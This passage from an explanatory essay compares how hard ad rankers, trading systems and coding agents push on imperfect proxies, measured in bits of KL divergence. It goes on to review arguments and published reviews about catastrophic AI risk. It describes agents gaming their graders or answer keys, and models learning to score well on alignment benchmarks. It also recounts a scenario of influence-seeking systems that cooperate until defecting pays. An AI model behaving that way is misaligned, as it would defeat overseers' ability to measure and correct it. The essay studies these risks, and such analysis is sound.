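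Changing the unit of decision has a larger effect. The next table gives KL divergence in bits and keeps each system's baseline fixed. The ranker always shows one particular ad, while its baseline picks uniformly at random from ten million. The trading system bets once a day on the direction of each of 500 stocks, while its baseline flips a coin for each. The agent diverges from its base model by 0.01 nats per token and writes 10,000 tokens per task. The daily totals assume 10¹⁴ page views and 10 million agent tasks a year, the same invented traffic used in the discussion of compute.

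| Unit | Ad ranker | Trading system | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ad, one order or one token | 23.3 | 1 | 0.014 |
| One page view, one portfolio or one task | 23.3 | 500 | 144 |
| One day's output | 6 × 10¹² | 500 | 4 × 10⁶ |

The ad ranker has the highest figure per smallest unit, the lowest per complete job, and the highest again over a day, when its total is more than ten billion times the trading system's. Better measurement wouldn't settle the order, because every figure in the table is already exact for the systems as described.

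### Adding up across decisions

KL divergence adds over independent decisions, so a billion ad choices a day at 23.3 bits each total 23.3 billion bits, about 160 million times the total for one of the agent's tasks. This ratio does not imply that the ranker pushes the world 160 million times as hard towards any particular outcome.

Two systems that each diverge from their baselines by 30 bits can increase expected harm by very different factors. Suppose an ad ranker chooses between two ads for each of 30 viewers, and one of the ads is for a misleading loan. The baseline flips a coin for each viewer, while the ranker always shows the loan ad, so the expected number of people who see it doubles from 15 to 30. Now suppose an agent takes 30 steps with two options at each, and it breaks into a company's network only if it picks the right option every time. A baseline that flips a coin at each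 step would succeed about once in a billion attempts, but the agent succeeds every time.

The ranker scores each ad separately, and what one viewer sees has no effect on the best ad for another. Harm from its choices can therefore add up, but it can't depend on many choices being right in combination. An agent is scored once, at the end of the task, so an early step can be useful only as preparation for a later one.

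This contrast between ad choices and agent steps has exceptions. Ads shown to the same person over a year can have a joint effect that no single ad has. A mistake in the ranking model also repeats on every page view, so a model that overrates misleading loans will do so for millions of people. That harm could be very large, though it grows in proportion to the number of views. If a platform trained its ranker on what each person buys over a year, the choices for that person would start to work as a plan, even if the KL per page view stayed the same.

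Trading orders combine differently because they share one pool of money. Knight Capital's 4 million orders were each small and followed no plan, but together they left the company holding billions of dollars in stock it didn't want.

The agent's daily total has the same problem as the ranker's. Its tasks, about 27,000 a day, are for different customers, and a shortcut in one task doesn't normally help with another. The total becomes meaningful if the agents share memory or send messages, as OpenAI's did while working on Navier–Stokes. So before calculating a total for any set of decisions, we need to know whether the system can use one decision to prepare for another, and whether its score rewards the combination.

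We can avoid this difficulty by measuring KL only on whether a specified harmful result happens, much as we can measure it for an agent on whether it passes its tests. This removes most of the ranker's trillions of bits, and what remains can be small. If a system turned an evenly matched election into a certain win for one candidate, the KL on the election result would be 1 bit. Making a one-in-a-billion accident certain would give about 30 bits, though the accident need not be 30 times as bad.

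### Comparisons that hold

Some comparisons avoid these reversals because both sides have the same task, baseline and unit. The simplest is between versions of one system. Suppose an ad platform releases ten new rankers, each raising conversions by 3% over the one before. Each ranker scores 0.04 bits against its predecessor, but the tenth scores 0.43 bits against a frozen copy of the original. Because viewers and ads change, the frozen copy has to run on current page views, so the platform would need to keep using it for a small random group of users.

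Developers of agents can also keep an old model and a fixed set of tasks, but they have to watch for changes in the agent's environment. Wahi argues that a clean comparison of ways to optimize an agent must hold its environment and available actions fixed. If an edited prompt also gives the agent access to files that contain the answer key, any gain in its score comes mainly from that access rather than the wording.

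Crediting part of an improvement to one component is harder. Qin and Zhang show that when components are added in a fixed order, their savings in bits sum to the total, but each component's share can depend on the order. For example, a search tool might save 10 bits when added first, and a checker added afterwards might save 2 more. If the checker came first, it might save 8 bits and the search tool 4. The total is 12 bits in both cases, but the search tool has the larger share in the first and the checker has the larger share in the second.

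Experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton suggest that comparing different optimizers on one proxy also works fairly well when they are matched on proxy score. This allows a limited comparison between an agent and a conventional trading system that do the same job. Suppose a firm backtests 1,000 worthless rules on one year of prices, and the best has a Sharpe ratio of 3.3. An agent writes only 50 rules for the same year, and its best also reaches 3.3. The agent then applied as much pressure on that proxy with 50 rules as the blind search did with 1,000.

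The agent's rule may still be worth more or less than the firm's. It might reflect real insight into prices and could keep earning money. Or the model's training text may have included which companies did well that year, which would raise the backtest score without any ability to forecast. Equal proxy scores measure how much optimization pressure each method applied, but the firm can learn what that pressure achieved only from later trading.

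The most useful comparison is a plot of the true outcome against the gain in the proxy. Wahi warns against comparing the difference between proxy and true reward across unrelated benchmarks, because that difference depends on the proxy's units. A ratio avoids this problem when both are in the same units. Earlier evidence gives one such ratio for each system.

| System | What the proxy counted | Share that was real |
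|---|---|---|
| Facebook ad campaigns, 2019–2020 | Conversions within seven days of a click | About 75% caused by the ad |
| Published stock-market rules | Returns in the original study | 74% after the study's sample, 42% after publication |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro | Tasks passed | 37% without retrieving a known solution |

These shares can be compared because each is a fraction of the proxy's own count. But each is an average at one level of optimization pressure, so we can't tell from it whether more pressure would help. If the first ten units of proxy gain add nine units of true value and the eleventh removes one, the average share is still 73%, even though further optimization now does harm.

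Finding the slope would take an experiment at several strengths of selection. An ad platform could let its ranker choose from random samples of 10, 1,000 and 100,000 eligible ads for different groups of users, then use holdouts to measure how many purchases the ads caused in each group. A trading firm could trade small sums using rules drawn from the top half, the top tenth and the top hundredth of its backtests. An agent's developer could use visible tests to pick the best of 1, 10 and 100 attempts, then grade each pick on hidden tests. The three curves would still have different units, but one could compare whether each was rising, flat or falling, which is closer to what people want to know than which system selects with more bits.

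### The case for a rough common scale

People who want a common scale can reply that it doesn't have to be precise. A bit is always one halving of probability, whether the subject is ads, trades or proofs, and Qin and Zhang measured the value of quite different tools in bits. If two systems differed by thousands of bits, a dispute over a few bits in the baseline wouldn't change which one ranked higher. A rough scale might also help a regulator who can't study every company's proxy in detail.

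The reversals are too large for this defence to work. In the example above, changing the baseline moved the coding agent from thousands of bits to less than one, and changing the unit moved the ad ranker from 23 bits to 6 trillion. A scale accurate to within a factor of ten can be very useful, but these choices change the figures by factors of thousands or billions.

Takahashi and Hayashi attach similar conditions to a related measure, information gained per joule. They call their scores "benchmark-relative rather than universal" and recommend them for comparing designs on a fixed benchmark at a fixed operating point. They count the choice of environment as part of the benchmark. They also advise describing the environment with as little redundant detail as possible, partly so that nobody can inflate a score by adding irrelevant variables. Near-copies of ads inflate a ranker's bits of selection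 in much the same way.

A common scale should also let people predict something from equal readings. For example, two objects at the same temperature exchange no heat when they touch, whatever they are made of. Equal bits of selection don't allow any comparable prediction across these systems. Twenty-three bits of selection on ads might raise conversions a hundredfold, while 500 bits on stock price forecasts might barely improve one day's profit. Knight Capital's faulty router lost more than $460 million with almost no bits of selection.

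The case for task-relative numbers therefore seems much stronger. Bits can still serve as a shared vocabulary, just as percentages are used for both interest rates and exam marks. Sharing a unit causes no trouble there because people don't use it to compare banks with schools.

### The argument from survival

A common scale makes it tempting to estimate how far agents are from catastrophe. Ad rankers and trading systems have pushed hard on imperfect proxies for many years, causing losses and probably much annoyance, but no catastrophe. The argument is that the danger threshold must lie above the pressure they apply, since they would otherwise have crossed it by now, and that any agent applying less pressure is therefore safe.

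The record provides evidence about ad rankers and trading systems. If each year of strong optimization carries the same chance of catastrophe, twenty years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, an annual chance above about 14%. Ten independent platforms with no catastrophe over the same period would lower that limit to about 1.5%.

Each ad counts as a separate trial only if a single ad could cause a catastrophe. If the danger comes from the combined effect of billions of ads, the number of trials is closer to the number of platforms times the years they have run. The resulting limit on the risk is far looser than one based on the 10¹⁵ ads a large platform might show in ten years. Optimization pressure has also been rising. Meta's latest rankers have been in use for only about a year, and a year without a catastrophe is hardly any evidence about the strongest pressure yet tried.

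Even a perfect record would only cover the proxies that were used. The theoretical results show that the threshold depends on the proxy's errors, the optimizer and the base policy it starts from, so if 23 bits of selection on predicted purchases does no harm, 23 bits on unit tests still might. The same amount of selection on predicted purchases might also do harm if the optimizer had more ways to act. A ranker can only choose which existing ad fills a slot. An agent told to increase predicted purchases might write new ads, email customers or change prices, and some of those actions could do damage that no choice among existing ads could.

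The record also reflects the limits people placed on these systems. Brokers must have controls on the orders they send, and ad platforms review ads before showing them. Removing those controls would not change any measure of optimization pressure, but it would make the record a much poorer guide to how the systems will behave.

For the same reasons, a very high figure for an agent doesn't show that catastrophe is close. The Navier–Stokes run was enormous but ended in a reliable check, while a coding agent that reads its own grading program might get a wrong solution accepted on its first attempt.

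### Harm without a visible event

The survival argument also assumes that people would recognize a catastrophe when it came. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes one that might have no obvious beginning. Machine learning is better at goals people can measure quickly than at ones they can't, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that work. It is easier to persuade someone to vote for a candidate than to help them decide whether the candidate deserves the vote, and easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime.

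In Christiano's account, people start by correcting bad proxies as they notice them. As the economy grows more complex, correcting them becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people hand the work to systems that also learn by trial and error on measurable goals. Companies increasingly profit by manipulating customers and regulators, and law enforcement keeps reported safety high by hiding its failures. People do get richer for a time, so informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. Human influence over the future shrinks, but there is never a point when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

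If harm builds this way, the absence of dramatic events is weak evidence of safety. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that ad and trading systems are doing slow, serious harm. Suppose also that the chance of seeing no dramatic event in twenty years is 95% if they are and 99% if they aren't. After twenty uneventful years, that person should lower their estimate of the probability of slow harm only from 50% to 49%.

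This doesn't make slow harm likely. A lack of visible harm doesn't support a theory just because the theory predicts it either, and the theory should still be tested even if its harms are hard to see. Societies have also long relied on poor measures, including exam results, crime figures and quarterly profits, and have often revised them when the damage became clear. Christiano expects such corrections to work for a while, so the disagreement is about whether people can keep correcting proxies as fast as optimizers find new gaps in them. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, safety also depends on whether corrections keep pace.

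Slow harm should show up in repeated measurements. On an ad platform, the share of counted conversions that ads cause might fall year after year. On a feed, people might value what they see less and less while spending more time on it. The evidence so far is limited and mixed. The studies of feeds on Twitter, Facebook and Instagram followed people for three months at most, which is too short to test a theory about harm that builds up over decades.

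In the essay's second scenario, training might produce systems that seek influence for themselves. Such systems would score well, because doing the assigned job well is a good way to gain influence. Christiano considers this very plausible unless people deliberately try to prevent it, though training by small steps might instead produce systems that broadly do the right thing before they are sophisticated enough to seek influence successfully. Early on, influence-seeking systems would be useful and look harmless. They might all fail together during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, at a point when people could no longer recover.

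Here, even a measured curve of true outcome against proxy gain could mislead, because both would rise together until the systems had more to gain by no longer cooperating. Small failures might give a warning, but Christiano points out that if people fix those efficiently, they may never see a medium-sized one. A clean record could then mean either that the systems are safe or that nobody has yet seen them in a situation where they would gain more by not cooperating.

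### Low risk because of limited capability

Assessments of today's most advanced agents rest on different reasoning from the survival argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined for METR Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

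The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions.

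Someone who relies on the survival argument hopes that strong pressure has proved harmless. Jurkovic and colleagues base their reassurance on what the models can't yet do, so it doesn't require the pressure to be weak or the proxies to be good. This is consistent with Marklund and colleagues' result that catastrophe requires competence. The reassurance is also temporary, because if limited capability is the main protection, each more capable model needs a new assessment, and a long run of harmless models provides little evidence about the next one.

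*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" since the previous edition. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be low, partly because of their limited capabilities. Limited capability has therefore been a reason for similar verdicts on models about a year apart, even though the later models are far more capable.

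An argument from limited capability also depends on measuring capability well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues first that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. According to the commentary, the company's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top for the tests to tell them apart. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

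That threshold concerns what a model can do, so a developer can at least try to test for it in advance. There is no equivalent test for a dangerous level of pressure on a proxy. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks, which would make the scores another proxy under pressure.

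Cotra also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed reinforcement learning to improve safety after models misbehaved in a series of incidents. Slower training gives people more time to find flaws in a proxy before a model learns to exploit them. A developer can slow training without knowing where the danger threshold lies, but the benefit depends on using the extra time to find and fix those flaws.
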